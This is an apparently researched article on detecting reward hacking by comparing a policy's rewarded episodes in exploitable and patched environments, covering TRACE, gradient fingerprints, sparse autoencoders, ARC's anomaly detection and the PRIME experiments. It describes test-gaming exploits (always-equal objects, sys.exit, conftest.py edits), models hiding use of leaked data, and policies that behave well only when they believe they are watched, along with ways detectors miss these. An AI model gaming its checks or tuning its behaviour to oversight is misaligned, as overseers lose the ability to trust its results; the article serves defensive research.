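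An experiment by Wang, Joshi and colleagues comes close to the cross-environment check. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on problems with leaked answers, then tested it on the same set of problems with and without the leak. Rewarded answers without the leak counted as honest, because the model had no way to hack there. They then used TRACE to separate these answers from hacks on the leaky versions. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that get flagged, on a scale from 0 to 1. TRACE scored nearly 1.0 on maths and about 0.6 on code. A larger language model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7 on maths and less than 0.1 on code.

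This is direct evidence that rewarded answers from secure environments can look different from hacks, at least for simple planted leaks. But the researchers used those answers only for testing and still set the threshold from the earlier policy. They suggest that future work calibrate it on a small set of problems believed to have no loopholes.

Engineers could set the threshold so that TRACE flags only 1% of rewarded secure episodes. This would help if the policy already hacked before reinforcement learning, because the original threshold would then be too high. It would also help if training made the policy write more reasoning than it needs, which raises scores on honest work.

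The secure verifier needs to score the unfinished answers in reference episodes, because a policy that is cut off early might use an exploit even in a task it would have solved honestly. The exploitable verifier would reward that answer and give the honest episode a high score.

TRACE measures effort, which is only loosely related to mechanism. Two unrelated exploits can have the same score, and an exploit that takes as much reasoning as the real task can score like an honest solution. The method also works poorly when the model can guess the answer without reasoning, as in multiple-choice questions. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that penalising high scores during training would teach models to hack in ways that keep the score low.

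### Gradient fingerprints

A gradient fingerprint records the weight changes that would make an answer more likely. A full fingerprint has one number for each of the model's weights, so Wang, Pham and colleagues shorten it. They choose the five layers where the activations change most from the previous layer, attach a small set of extra weights to each, and calculate the changes only for those extra weights. A random projection then compresses the result to 1,024 numbers.

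The method has no trusted set, so a human expert (in the experiments, a strong language model) looks at the 16 answers nearest the centre of each of the two clusters and decides which cluster looks like hacking. This takes much less labelling than training a classifier, but the expert still has to recognise the exploit from a few examples.

The researchers used leaked-answer problems like those in the TRACE experiments, along with multiple-choice logic questions that a model could answer by guessing. An answer to a maths or coding problem counted as a hack if it was correct with the right hint and failed with a wrong one. On code and logic, fingerprints reached an F1 of about 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for TRACE. On maths, their F1 fell from 0.77 at step 5 to 0.16 by step 20, when 92% of answers were hacks.

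The judge overestimated how honest the better cluster was. At five points in the coding run, it called 94–100% of its samples from that cluster honest, while swapping the hints gave a figure of only 55–59%. The judge still picked the right cluster, since the other was only about 9% honest, but the cluster it labelled honest contained many hacks.

Filtering by fingerprint was nevertheless useful in training. For maths, Wang, Pham and colleagues further trained a partly trained model on those of its correct answers whose fingerprints looked most honest. Of these answers, 88% passed the hint test, compared with 71% when they selected with TRACE. The resulting model solved 37.1% of test problems honestly, compared with 35.0% for selection with TRACE and 32.0% for random selection. A model trained without leaked answers reached 48.4%.

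Rewarded secure episodes could replace the judge. Engineers would calculate fingerprints for the secure and exploitable episodes and cluster them all together. A cluster with many exploitable episodes and almost no secure ones would be suspicious, even if nobody could say what was wrong with its answers.

The secure episodes could also reduce the loss of accuracy late in training by making the groups more equal in size. If 736 of 800 rewarded episodes are hacks, only 64 are honest. Adding 600 rewarded secure episodes would give 736 hacks and 664 honest episodes. This would work only if the fingerprints did not also reflect the patch. Removing a leaked answer changes the prompt, so the clusters might separate the two kinds of prompt instead of two mechanisms.

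### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few *features* from a large set. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to something recognisable, which single activations seldom do.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* trains its classifier on features from the last four layers of two variants of a model, one tuned on reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions. The monitor averages the classifier's estimates over all the words in an answer and the four layers, and reports a hack if the average is at least 0.5.

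The researchers then tested the monitor on held-out variants trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples. Measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers, the monitor's F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 across three model families.

These are good results, but it is unclear what the classifier detected. It learned to treat everything the first variant wrote as hacking and everything the second wrote as normal, so it could have learned signs of how each variant was trained. Those signs would not help separate a single policy's exploits from its honest work. Results from Wang, Pham and colleagues give some reason for concern, since a linear classifier trained on one policy's activations stayed at an F1 of about 0.5 on their maths problems.

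Of the tools tested since Redwood's work, this monitor depends most on labelled exploits, because training it requires enough examples of them. Engineers could instead train the classifier to distinguish rewarded exploitable episodes from rewarded secure ones, all from the same policy, without knowing which exploitable episodes were hacks. Such a classifier estimates how much more common each case is in the exploitable set than in the secure set, and Blanchard and colleagues proved that ranking cases by this ratio is best. The classifier would need to judge tasks it had not trained on, and the patch would have to be invisible, because otherwise the classifier could learn to recognise the patch.

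Sparse autoencoders can also work with only a trusted set. Johnston and colleagues counted how many features were active in a new case but never in the trusted set. On Llama, the average AUROC was 0.74, with nearly perfect scores on addition and chance-level scores on some other tasks. With rewarded secure episodes as the reference, the count would show how much of an episode's computation never appears when the listed exploits are blocked. A sort that uses an unusual but honest method might also activate new features, so a high count would justify inspecting the episode but would not prove cheating.

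### How finely to group

None of these methods determines how many mechanisms there are. Wang, Pham and colleagues compared several groupings of the same maths answers at step 10. The standard clustering method gave an F1 of 0.75 with two groups, 0.72 with three and 0.63 with four. A more flexible method gave 0.76 with four groups, so the best number of groups depends partly on how the method draws boundaries. That number can also change during training. On the logic questions, the fingerprints formed roughly two clusters at step 10 and three by step 25, and forcing them into two at step 25 made detection worse.

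Groups that are too coarse may reflect something other than mechanisms. When Keenan and colleagues mapped the similarities between outputs, the quirky model's cases separated first by answer ("True" or "False") and then by character. Images separated first by the class the model assigned them. In a coding environment, the largest groups might be sorting problems and graph problems, each mixing honest solutions with exploits. Each group would then still earn reward in the secure environments, which would hide the exploit's share.

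Keenan and colleagues handled this in one version of their method by ignoring direct similarities between images with the same predicted class. For code, engineers could ignore similarities between answers to the same problem. Two objects that always compare equal, written for different problems, would still be grouped together, but an exploit and a genuine sort would not be grouped just because both involve sorting.

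Grouping outputs too finely causes a different problem. Suppose each episode in the earlier example, with its 520 exploits and 280 honest solutions, counts as its own mechanism. If the engineers score the same outputs with both verifiers, the 520 exploits appear only in the exploitable set. But each has a share of 0.125%, far below the 5% needed for a flag, so the check flags nothing. The engineers are left with a list of outputs on which the verifiers disagree, which only repeats what the reward gap showed, honest bugs included. If the policy runs separately in each version, the two sets have no mechanism in common, and the distance between them is 1 whether or not the policy cheats.

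Engineers can test a grouping before they use it to look for unknown exploits. If the share of episodes in each group differs greatly between random halves of the secure episodes, the groups are too fine for the number of episodes. The grouping should also separate listed exploits from honest work. To check that it is not merely tuned to those exploits, engineers could choose the grouping with one type of exploit left out, then see whether it separates that type too. They should repeat this for each family of tasks, since Johnston and colleagues found that success on one task is weak evidence of success on another. Even then, some mechanisms may be impossible to tell apart in principle.

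Another option is to avoid groups and score each exploitable episode against the secure reference set, as outlier scores and functional attribution do. Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing the alarm threshold to give a fixed rate of false alarms on trusted data, such as 5%. If the false alarm rate is $\alpha$ and the detector flags a share $f$ of the exploitable episodes, the share $\pi$ that comes from abnormal mechanisms must satisfy

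$$\pi \ge \frac{f-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

The bound follows because the detector can flag at most all of the abnormal episodes and a share $\alpha$ of the others. With a false alarm rate of 1% and 400 of 800 episodes flagged, at least 49% of the 800 would be abnormal. This assumes that honest work triggers false alarms equally often in both kinds of environment, so engineers should measure $\alpha$ on secure episodes that were not used to build the detector and that match the exploitable ones in difficulty.

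## What a mismatch shows and when the check is wrong

A mismatch is only a difference between two samples. To conclude from it that a policy is gaming its verifier takes an argument with four premises. Nobody appears to have published the argument in this form, so the wording here is a reconstruction:

1. In the secure set, the policy earns nearly all of its reward by doing the task.
2. Exploits earn reward through a different mechanism from honest work.
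3. The detector can tell the two mechanisms apart.
4. Harmless differences between the sets cause a smaller mismatch than an exploit would, or one that engineers can recognise as harmless.

If harmless differences are large and hard to recognise, honest work will trigger false alarms. If any of the other premises is false, the policy may be able to cheat without causing a mismatch.

### Exploits that survive the patch

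Builders block only the exploits on their list, so the secure set can still contain others. An exploit that earns the same share of the rewards in both sets causes no mismatch, so the detector classifies it as normal.

The check can miss a listed exploit if even a few instances still pass in the secure set. In the earlier fixed-habit example, the exploit earned 520 of the 800 rewards in the exploitable set and none of the 280 in the secure set. Suppose a small gap in the patch lets three of the 520 exploits pass. The exploit then accounts for 3 of 283 rewarded secure episodes, or 1.06%, which is just over the 1% limit for "nearly absent", so the check doesn't flag it. ARC's rule with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ also treats it as normal.

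The ratio of the two shares is less fragile. It is still about 61 for the exploit, versus 0.35 for each honest method, so ranking mechanisms by this ratio would put the exploit at the top. But if half of the exploits survive, the ratio falls to 1.35, a figure that an ordinary change in the mix of tasks could produce.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, notes that when a verifier systematically accepts certain wrong answers, a policy can exploit the error only if it can reach whatever triggers it. In an experiment by Li that the survey covers, a policy discovered such an error in a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. Of the wrong answers the judge accepted, 88% were empty, and training collapsed in five of ten runs. If both versions of a task used that judge, empty answers would earn reward in both.

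Earlier training can also make a policy more likely to find an exploit. The survey describes six models trained on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of them, both Qwen models, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while the others hacked little or not at all. Engineers therefore have to audit the rewarded secure episodes of the policy they are checking, using methods that don't rely on the same verifier. For such methods, Zeng and colleagues point to EvilGenie, a benchmark that compares held-out tests, language model judges, and a search for edited test files.

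### Exploits that resemble honest work

The always-equal object has so little in common with a sort that a different mechanism seems likely. Other exploits are much closer to honest work. Suppose the policy has to write a function that returns the median of a list, and it writes this:

```python
def median(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[len(numbers) // 2]
```

The function is correct for any list with an odd number of entries. For an even number, the median is the average of the two middle values, but the function returns the larger one. If the verifier tests only odd-length lists, the function earns full reward.

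The policy may have missed even-length lists by mistake. Or it may have predicted that the tests would only use lists like 3, 1, 2 and written just enough code to pass them. Careful programmers also think about likely tests, because it reminds them of cases they might miss. The same routine of predicting the tests and writing code to pass them could produce a full solution when the policy predicts thorough tests and a partial one when it doesn't.

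Suppose this routine earns all 400 of a policy's rewards in the exploitable set, including 150 for partial solutions. An invisible patch adds the missing tests, and only the other 250 solutions still pass. The routine's share is 100% in both sets, so the distance is zero and the check flags nothing, although more than a third of the original rewards were undeserved. Engineers would notice the drop from 400 to 250 if they reported totals as well as shares, but they could not tell from the totals whether the 150 partial solutions were cheats or mistakes.

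Some evidence suggests that models reason about their evaluators without cheating. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured how well models could model an evaluator when probed directly, separately from whether they exploited it. In all three model families of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned version scored higher than the base model, with scores rising from 0.62 to 0.74 for Qwen, from 0.60 to 0.68 for OLMo and from 0.65 to 0.82 for Llama 3. The researchers suggest that safety behaviour partly stops this ability from turning into reward hacking. In their environment, visible hacking appeared only in models that had the ability.

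These results suggest that a detector that responds to reasoning about the evaluator will detect such reasoning in honest models too. They do not show that honest and dishonest answers use the same internal computation.

Whether two mechanisms count as different also depends on how one describes them. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, gives the example of expecting to find food in a shop because the staff are fairly competent and stocking the shelves is their job. He doesn't know where they buy the food, but he sees no other concise way to explain events in a world full of agents. This kind of explanation is dangerous when an AI is assigned to guard a diamond in a vault, because "The AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is very competent" is equally true whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

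The description "the policy is good at getting reward" applies equally to honest work and exploits. This problem is most serious when a single decision routine runs in both sets and determines whether the policy cheats.

### Two ways to pass the Fermat test

Two mechanisms can differ even when no available detector can separate them. The tools tested so far fail on some tasks. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* reports that its signal followed a different pattern over time in each model, and that its features and classifiers may become less stable when the data change. Better tools might solve these problems, but Christiano's deeper concern, in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, is that there may be no efficient way to distinguish some pairs of mechanisms.

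His example is the Fermat test, a quick way to check whether a large number $n$ is prime:

1. Pick a random whole number $a$ smaller than $n$.
2. Divide $a^n$ by $n$ and keep the remainder.
3. If the remainder is $a$, the number passes.

Every prime passes. For $n = 5$ and $a = 2$, $2^5 = 32$, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Most other numbers fail. For $n = 6$ and $a = 2$, $2^6 = 64$, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6. But a few numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of $a$. The smallest is 561, which is $3 \times 11 \times 17$.

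A number $n$ passes the Fermat test for every $a$ exactly when it has no repeated prime factor and $p-1$ divides $n-1$ for each prime $p$ that divides $n$. A prime meets this condition because its only prime factor is itself. The Carmichael number $561 = 3 \cdot 11 \cdot 17$ meets it by coincidence, because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. The test therefore gives the same result for primes and Carmichael numbers, even though they pass for different reasons.

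Suppose someone uses the Fermat test to search for a large prime with some extra property. If the property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search may well end with a Carmichael number. In reinforcement learning, earning reward is like passing the test, doing the task is like being prime, and using an exploit is like being a Carmichael number. When a task is very hard to do honestly, training may similarly favour exploits because they are easier to find.

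Better tests, such as the Rabin–Miller test, can separate the two kinds of number. Rabin–Miller uses the fact that when $n$ is prime, only 1 and −1 (meaning $n-1$) leave a remainder of 1 when squared and divided by $n$. With $n = 561$ and $a = 2$, both $2^{560}$ and $2^{280}$ leave a remainder of 1, but $2^{140}$ leaves 67. Since $67^2 = 4489 = 8 \times 561 + 1$, 67 is another square root of 1, so 561 is not prime.

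Christiano knew of an efficient way to tell apart every pair of clearly distinct mechanisms he had considered. He still guessed there was only about a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. Such a claim would cover every possible computation, so he considered the lack of a known counterexample weak evidence for it. A good test may also exist without anyone being able to find it. People knew the Fermat primality test for many years before they had a robust test in the 1970s, and Christiano saw no obvious way to derive the robust test from the Fermat test automatically.

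The 20% does not estimate the chance that a cross-environment check will work. ARC looks for methods that hold up in the worst case, so a single exotic counterexample would matter to it. Engineers checking a coding policy only need to separate the exploits it actually uses from its honest work. The Fermat example shows that this separation could fail, but gives little evidence of how often.

A related worry comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. ARC accepts that if a model's weights could hide an algorithm this way, studying the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. This is one reason it plans to watch training as it happens. Nobody has shown that ordinary reinforcement learning hides exploits like this.

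Christiano argues that if some mechanisms really are indistinguishable, other approaches have the same problem. If no efficient way of recognising tampering exists, training a model to answer questions honestly cannot teach it to report tampering, and interpretability tools cannot reveal the difference. His first fallback is to secure the sensors until tampering with them is harder than doing the intended task. People would install many redundant sensors and study how each could fail. They could also apply a very cautious standard, because they would only have to decide whether a recorded set of actions might have involved tampering. He still finds the prospect frightening, because the most capable systems would be inclined to tamper and only the defenders' greater physical power would stop them.

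For reinforcement learning, this fallback means hardening the verifiers. If hardening worked in every training environment, the policy would have little left to exploit. Hardening could therefore make the cross-environment check less necessary, though it would not fix the check itself.

In another, less demanding fallback of Christiano's, engineers would harden the sensors enough that nobody could fool them by accident, then look for signs that the AI was deliberately trying to. This fits some exploits better than others, because a policy is unlikely to write an always-equal object by accident but could easily write the faulty median function that way. As a third approach, he considers defining what it means for an AI to "know" that it is tampering, detecting only that kind of tampering, and verifying separately that the AI understands its situation well enough.

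### A clever defence and a second sensor

A difference between mechanisms is not enough to show that something harmful has happened. In ARC's clever-defence case, a detector trained only on days without a theft may flag a new way of stopping a thief as readily as it flags tampering.

Using the current policy's secure episodes as the reference avoids some of these false alarms, but only if the secure tasks require the same skills as the exploitable ones. Suppose 40 of the 800 rewarded exploitable episodes involve files too large to fit in memory, and the policy reads them a piece at a time. If no secure task has such a file, this honest method appears in 5% of the rewarded exploitable episodes and none of the secure ones, so the check flags it.

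ARC's proposed fix is the pressure plate under the diamond, which lets the detector look for the latest common cause of the camera and plate readings.

To apply this, the detector considers only explanations that meet two conditions. The explanation must account for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the reference cases in which both readings look normal, and it must account for each reading separately in the new case. Among these, the detector chooses the explanation that explains the least about why the two readings agree in the new case. If even this explanation accounts for the agreement, the detector accepts the case.

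| Possible step in the explanation | Can the detector leave it out? |
|---|---|
| The diamond is safe, so the readings agree | No, because the reference cases depend on it |
| A clever defence keeps the diamond safe | No, if a defence produced the new readings |
| Tampering makes each reading look normal | No, if tampering produced the new readings |
| Tampering makes the readings agree | Yes, because the reference cases hardly need it |

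The detector accepts a clever defence because the first two steps together explain why the readings agree. It flags tampering because it can explain each reading individually but not why they agree.

In a coding task with two verifiers as the sensors, the detector should accept reading a large file in pieces even if no secure episode used that method. The repair still relies on a clean reference set. If one exploit fools both verifiers, perhaps by changing software they share, and earns many of the rewards in the secure set, the detector cannot explain the reference cases without that exploit. It therefore cannot leave out the last step in the table and will accept the exploit as normal.

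This remains a proposal. Christiano announced his return as ARC's executive director in *Returning to ARC* (2026), where he wrote that ARC had not recently spent much time on defining goals by the causes of what people observe. He expected the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

### Differences in difficulty, length and subject

Ordinary differences between tasks can also cause a large mismatch. Suppose a policy that never cheats has two methods. It plans first on 80% of long tasks and 20% of short ones, and otherwise writes code directly. If 70% of the rewarded exploitable episodes involve long tasks, planning has a share of

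$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

If only 10% of the rewarded secure episodes involve long tasks, its share among those episodes is $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.26$. The distance between the sets is 0.36 even though the policy did not hack the reward.

The check would not flag planning in this example, because planning is still common in the secure set. Differences in length or difficulty often change how frequently a policy uses a method without eliminating it. Differences in subject are more likely to cause a false flag. If only the exploitable set contains database tasks, every method specific to databases will be missing from the secure set.

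Matched pairs reduce all three differences but do not remove them, since the policy may still earn its rewards on different tasks in the two sets. Engineers can correct for some of this by comparing episodes within bands, such as long and short tasks. In the example, planning's share is 80% among long tasks and 20% among short tasks in both sets, so the mismatch disappears within each band.

The engineers should also look at the tasks behind each flag. If every flagged episode involves a large file, they can add large files to the secure set and repeat the comparison. A legitimate method should then start earning reward there, while a blocked exploit should still fail.

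### How many flags are real

Suppose engineers use the secure set to calibrate a detector that scores one episode at a time. It catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of honest episodes. If exploits make up 1% of 10,000 rewarded episodes, the detector flags 90 of the 100 exploits and 495 of the 9,900 honest episodes. Only 90 of the 585 flagged episodes, or about 15%, are exploits.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of the episodes are exploits, $s$ is the share of exploits that the detector catches and $\alpha$ is its false alarm rate, then the share of flags that are real is

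$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

The result depends heavily on $\pi$, which can vary greatly even between related models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cites a benchmark of tool use on which DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%. R1-Zero, a variant that received reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. The survey calls this suggestive evidence about the effect of such training and warns that exploit rates depend on the tasks and the surrounding software. Used here only as examples of how common exploits might be among rewarded episodes, the two rates give very different results:

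| Share of episodes that are exploits | Real flags, 5% false alarms | Real flags, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 10% | 35% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% |
| 13.9% | 74% | 94% |
| 65% | 97% | 99% |

A check may still be useful even if only 15% of the episodes it flags are exploits. Someone who read 585 episodes at random would expect to find about six exploits, while someone who read the 585 flagged episodes would find 90. But automatically penalising every flagged episode would punish honest work more than five times as often as cheating.

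Requiring two detectors to agree could help. If their errors were independent, they would both flag 81 of the 100 exploits and about 25 honest episodes, so roughly 77% of the joint flags would be real exploits. However, the activation-based detectors that Johnston and colleagues tested mostly failed on the same tasks, so the improvement could be much smaller.

Grouping flagged episodes by mechanism can also reduce the reviewer's work. If most of the 495 false alarms come from a few legitimate methods, the reviewer can clear each group after reading several examples. But a group that looks legitimate may also contain exploits.

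### Criticism of ARC's programme

The cross-environment check can use approximate tools, so it does not require ARC's whole programme to succeed. But it borrows the programme's idea that good results reached for the wrong reasons leave a detectable trace, so criticism of the programme is also relevant to the check. In *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, ARC calls the aim of detecting such cases "mechanism distinction" and presents mechanistic anomaly detection as its most promising route to it.

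Matolcsi, whose critical posts ARC recommends to people who want to understand the objections, worries most about finding explanations for facts that a model simply learned from data. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the model explains why Obama became president. An explanation has to include some facts of this kind without explaining them. But if it can also include "the model behaves well when asked to" without explaining it, it will miss a model that is only pretending. In reward hacking, the equivalent would be to include "the policy's code passes the tests" without explaining how it passes them.

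Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything within a computation and to accept from outside it only facts about data, preferring the simplest ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC should not accept it as given. He admits that this makes the programme look much more ambitious. Most of the difficulty now lies in explaining computations, including those of neural networks that work in a well-defined environment such as a Python interpreter. Coding policies that cheat on tests work in much the same setting.

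Progress on that problem is limited. In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks. He thinks good explanations very likely exist for all computational phenomena, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is tractable for neural networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI surpasses human researchers. Matolcsi reports that people at ARC usually put the chance of success at 10–20%, and says that his own estimate would be much lower.

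There is even less evidence that mechanistic anomaly detection works. An ARC researcher, giving a personal view of the programme, writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". The same researcher believes the method would solve reward hacking if it worked, but says ARC has mostly set it aside for now while it tries to understand why models perform well.

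Another critic, commenting on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, liked mechanism distinction but objected to its theoretical basis. ARC's theory of explanation grew out of assumptions about which parts of a system are statistically independent, and the critic saw no strong evidence that this was the right basis for understanding neural networks. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique its work on explanations had received. It conceded that it had focused too much on one specific version of the theory, but defended the broader search for a mathematical account of explanation.

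A commenter on *Returning to ARC* raised a different objection, that following an instruction literally can be helpful in one situation and negligent in another, depending on facts found in neither the instruction nor the model. Even a complete account of the computation would not show which it was. In the earlier disk image case, a perfect detector could show that the policy made a hard link instead of a copy, but the owner would have to say whether a hard link was good enough.

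## Policies that recognise which environments are exploitable

In the 1,000-task example, the check flagged the exploit for both the fixed-habit policy and the conditional policy, which exploited only where it judged that an exploit would work. But a clean record in secure environments means much less for the conditional policy than for the fixed-habit one.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, distinguishes reward-seekers, which act on what they believe their grader rewards, from models with fixed habits. Its example of a fixed habit is a model that always marks difficult tests so that the testing tool skips them, without ever reasoning about how it will be scored. A conditional policy may be a reward-seeker, but it could also have learned something simpler, such as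 that tasks with a certain folder tend to have weak tests.

Two rates capture the difference between a fixed habit and a conditional policy. Let $u_E$ be the share of all episodes in the exploitable set in which the policy tries a listed exploit, and $u_S$ the same share in the secure set. Both rates include failed attempts. The *recognition gap* is

$$g = u_E - u_S$$

The policy with the fixed habit tried the exploit on 520 of the 1,000 tasks in each set, so its gap is zero. The conditional policy tried it on 520 tasks in the exploitable set and none in the secure set, so its gap is 0.52.

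If the patch is invisible to the policy, any gap is due to chance. A policy can therefore recognise an exploitable environment only from a visible clue, such as the grader's index in Thaman's log task.

### How recognition can sharpen the comparison

A conditional policy gives engineers a better reference set. In the example, the policy honestly solved 140 of the tasks that it exploited in the other version, so engineers can compare an exploit with an honest solution to the same task by the same policy. This reduces the risk that a detector flags exploits only because they come from harder tasks.

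Recognition also makes the check less sensitive to small gaps in a patch. In the earlier leaky-patch example, three of the 520 exploits still passed, which was enough to prevent a flag. If a conditional policy misjudges 5% of those tasks, it tries the exploit on 26 of them. At the same pass rate, the expected number that earn reward is 0.15. Even if one succeeded, it would account for about 0.2% of the secure rewards, so the check would still flag the exploit.

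Finally, a large recognition gap is itself informative, because it shows that the policy's choice to exploit depends on the environment.

These advantages require a visible patch, so engineers still have to make sure that the detector is not simply responding to the patch.

### Good behaviour that does not carry over

If a policy attempts an exploit equally often whether or not it would work, engineers can measure how often it cheats by counting its failed attempts on the secure set. If they saw no attempts in 1,000 secure tasks, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the policy attempts the exploit less than about 0.3% of the time, and the same limit would apply to similar exploitable tasks.

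For a conditional policy, the limit applies only to environments that the policy classifies as secure. The same 1,000 clean episodes are consistent with a policy that cheats at every opportunity elsewhere. Engineers can partly compensate by measuring $u_E$ directly on the exploitable set. But that set contains only known exploits, and the policy may behave differently in environments in neither set.

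*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes the same problem for oversight in general. If a model behaves well because it believes that someone is watching, it will behave well only when it believes this. The paper gives the example of a model that is working in a setting with sensitive data and might conclude that its actions are less likely to be logged. The model could also be wrong about this, and misbehave in front of a monitor it did not expect.

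Engineers could try to create the situation they are worried about and see what the model does. According to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, this can be very hard when the model's behaviour depends on its oversight, so any behavioural measure has to change what the model believes. An exploitable test environment is useful only if the policy also believes it is exploitable.

### One routine in both sets

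A conditional policy has to check whether an exploit would work before choosing what to do. It might read the test files, look for leaked answers or try a harmless change to see whether the verifier detects it. The policy runs these checks in both exploitable and non-exploitable environments, and only its later steps differ.

The result of the check then depends on which part of the episode the detector measures. With the numbers from the conditional policy, the two extremes are as follows:

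| What the detector groups by | Exploitable set | Secure set | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The routine for choosing | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| What the policy did after choosing | Exploit 65%, method A 25%, method B 10% | Exploit 0%, method A 71.4%, method B 28.6% | 0.65 |

Many detectors would fall somewhere between the two. Suppose a coding agent makes 20 tool calls, 18 to inspect the environment and two to write the submission. A detector that averages activations over the whole episode mostly measures the inspection, which looks much the same whether or not the agent then cheats. Measuring only the steps that produce the submission would give a clearer contrast between cheating and honest episodes, although those steps may also share a lot of computation across the two.

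*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* offers some evidence of shared computation. The researchers looked for directions in a coding model's activations that corresponded to judging whether a solution was correct, predicting whether flawed tests would accept it, and working out how to exploit them. Removing all three lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without an evaluator barely fell, from 0.61 to 0.59. But the model also produced more ordinary failures and fewer partial solutions, which pass the flawed tests and some of the full ones. The same directions therefore seem to contribute to both cheating and work that is at least partly honest.

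A policy that searches an environment for flaws is not necessarily cheating, because it might be doing so to report them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, describes tests in which models came across data they had been told not to use. Mythos 5 sometimes concealed this, as other Claude models did, but it volunteered that it had seen leaked information much more often than earlier models. A detector that flagged every search for flaws would also flag this useful behaviour.

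### Exploit knowledge in the reference set

The secure set is supposed to provide reference activations for honest work. If the policy considers an exploit in every secure episode and rejects it because it would not work, those activations still contain information about the exploit.

This matters for detectors that look for anything new, such as Johnston and colleagues' count of unfamiliar features. In a hypothetical example, using the always-equal object activates 30 features that ordinary sorting never does. If the policy had not considered the exploit in the secure set, all 30 would count as new. If it had considered and rejected the exploit there, perhaps 25 would already appear in the reference set, and only five would count as new.

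A detector that tests what caused the reward, as Christiano proposed, should ignore a thought that had no effect on the output. With a conditional policy, however, the thought does have an effect, since the policy did the task partly because it found no exploit that would work. "The policy takes whichever route earns reward" would then explain both the honest episodes and the cheating ones.

Models can find exploits that they seldom use, so a low exploit rate is poor evidence that a policy can't cheat. EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20b on examples of exploits and then tested them on 13 types of exploit that were not in the training data. When prompted to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, but Qwen's rate fell below 5%.

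### What remains after honest training

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* followed this kind of knowledge through reinforcement learning. The researchers call it PRIME, after the title. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an openly available coding model, on 3,200 competition programming problems. The reward was the share of tests that a solution passed in an incomplete test suite with three exploits:

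- the always-equal object;
- `sys.exit`, which stops the test process early;
- `conftest.py`, a file that changes how the testing tool runs.

The complete test suite supplied the intended reward. An answer counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete suite and less than 0.1 on the complete one.

To measure what the model knew, the researchers showed it a fixed set of solutions that were hacks by this definition. They asked it whether each solution was correct, whether it would pass limited tests, and how it could pass while failing the task. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of solutions for which all three answers received at least 4. People who checked a sample of the grades agreed with the two models 92% of the time.

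In the first run, the model's knowledge developed in stages. Its score for judging correctness passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, its score for predicting the tests at step 47, and its score for explaining the exploit at step 103. Hacking reached a sustained rate of 25% only at about step 164 and eventually levelled off near 65%.

At about step 180, when the hack rate was 0.40 and the probe score 0.74, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards. They did not tell the model about the change.

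Each of three copies blocked two of the exploits and left a different one open. Hacking moved to the exploit that still worked. After 60 more steps, the remaining exploit's hack rate was 0.61 for the always-equal object, 0.54 for `conftest.py`, and 0.49 for `sys.exit`. The remaining exploit accounted for 85–91% of all hacks in each copy. The model got better at explaining that exploit 12 to 17 steps before it started using the exploit more.

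The intended reward and a random reward both suppressed hacking, but they had very different effects on the probe score:

| Reward after step 180 | Hack rate | Probe score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete tests, all exploits open | Near 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Intended reward | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Random number between 0 and 1 | 0.04–0.07 | About 0.15 |

Under the intended reward, the hack rate fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps and then to 0.03, while the probe score stayed near 0.73 for most of that time. In another copy, the researchers trained with the intended reward for 80 steps and then restored the exploitable tests. The hack rate returned to 0.25 in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. The probe score also stayed at 0.73 when the researchers blocked all three known exploits.

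Training on the intended reward therefore stopped the model from cheating without removing its knowledge of how to cheat, which is good evidence that a well-behaved policy can retain exploit knowledge. It is not evidence that the model recognises exploitable environments, because the model saw only the problem statement and could not tell which tests would run. Its behaviour changed because training changed its weights.

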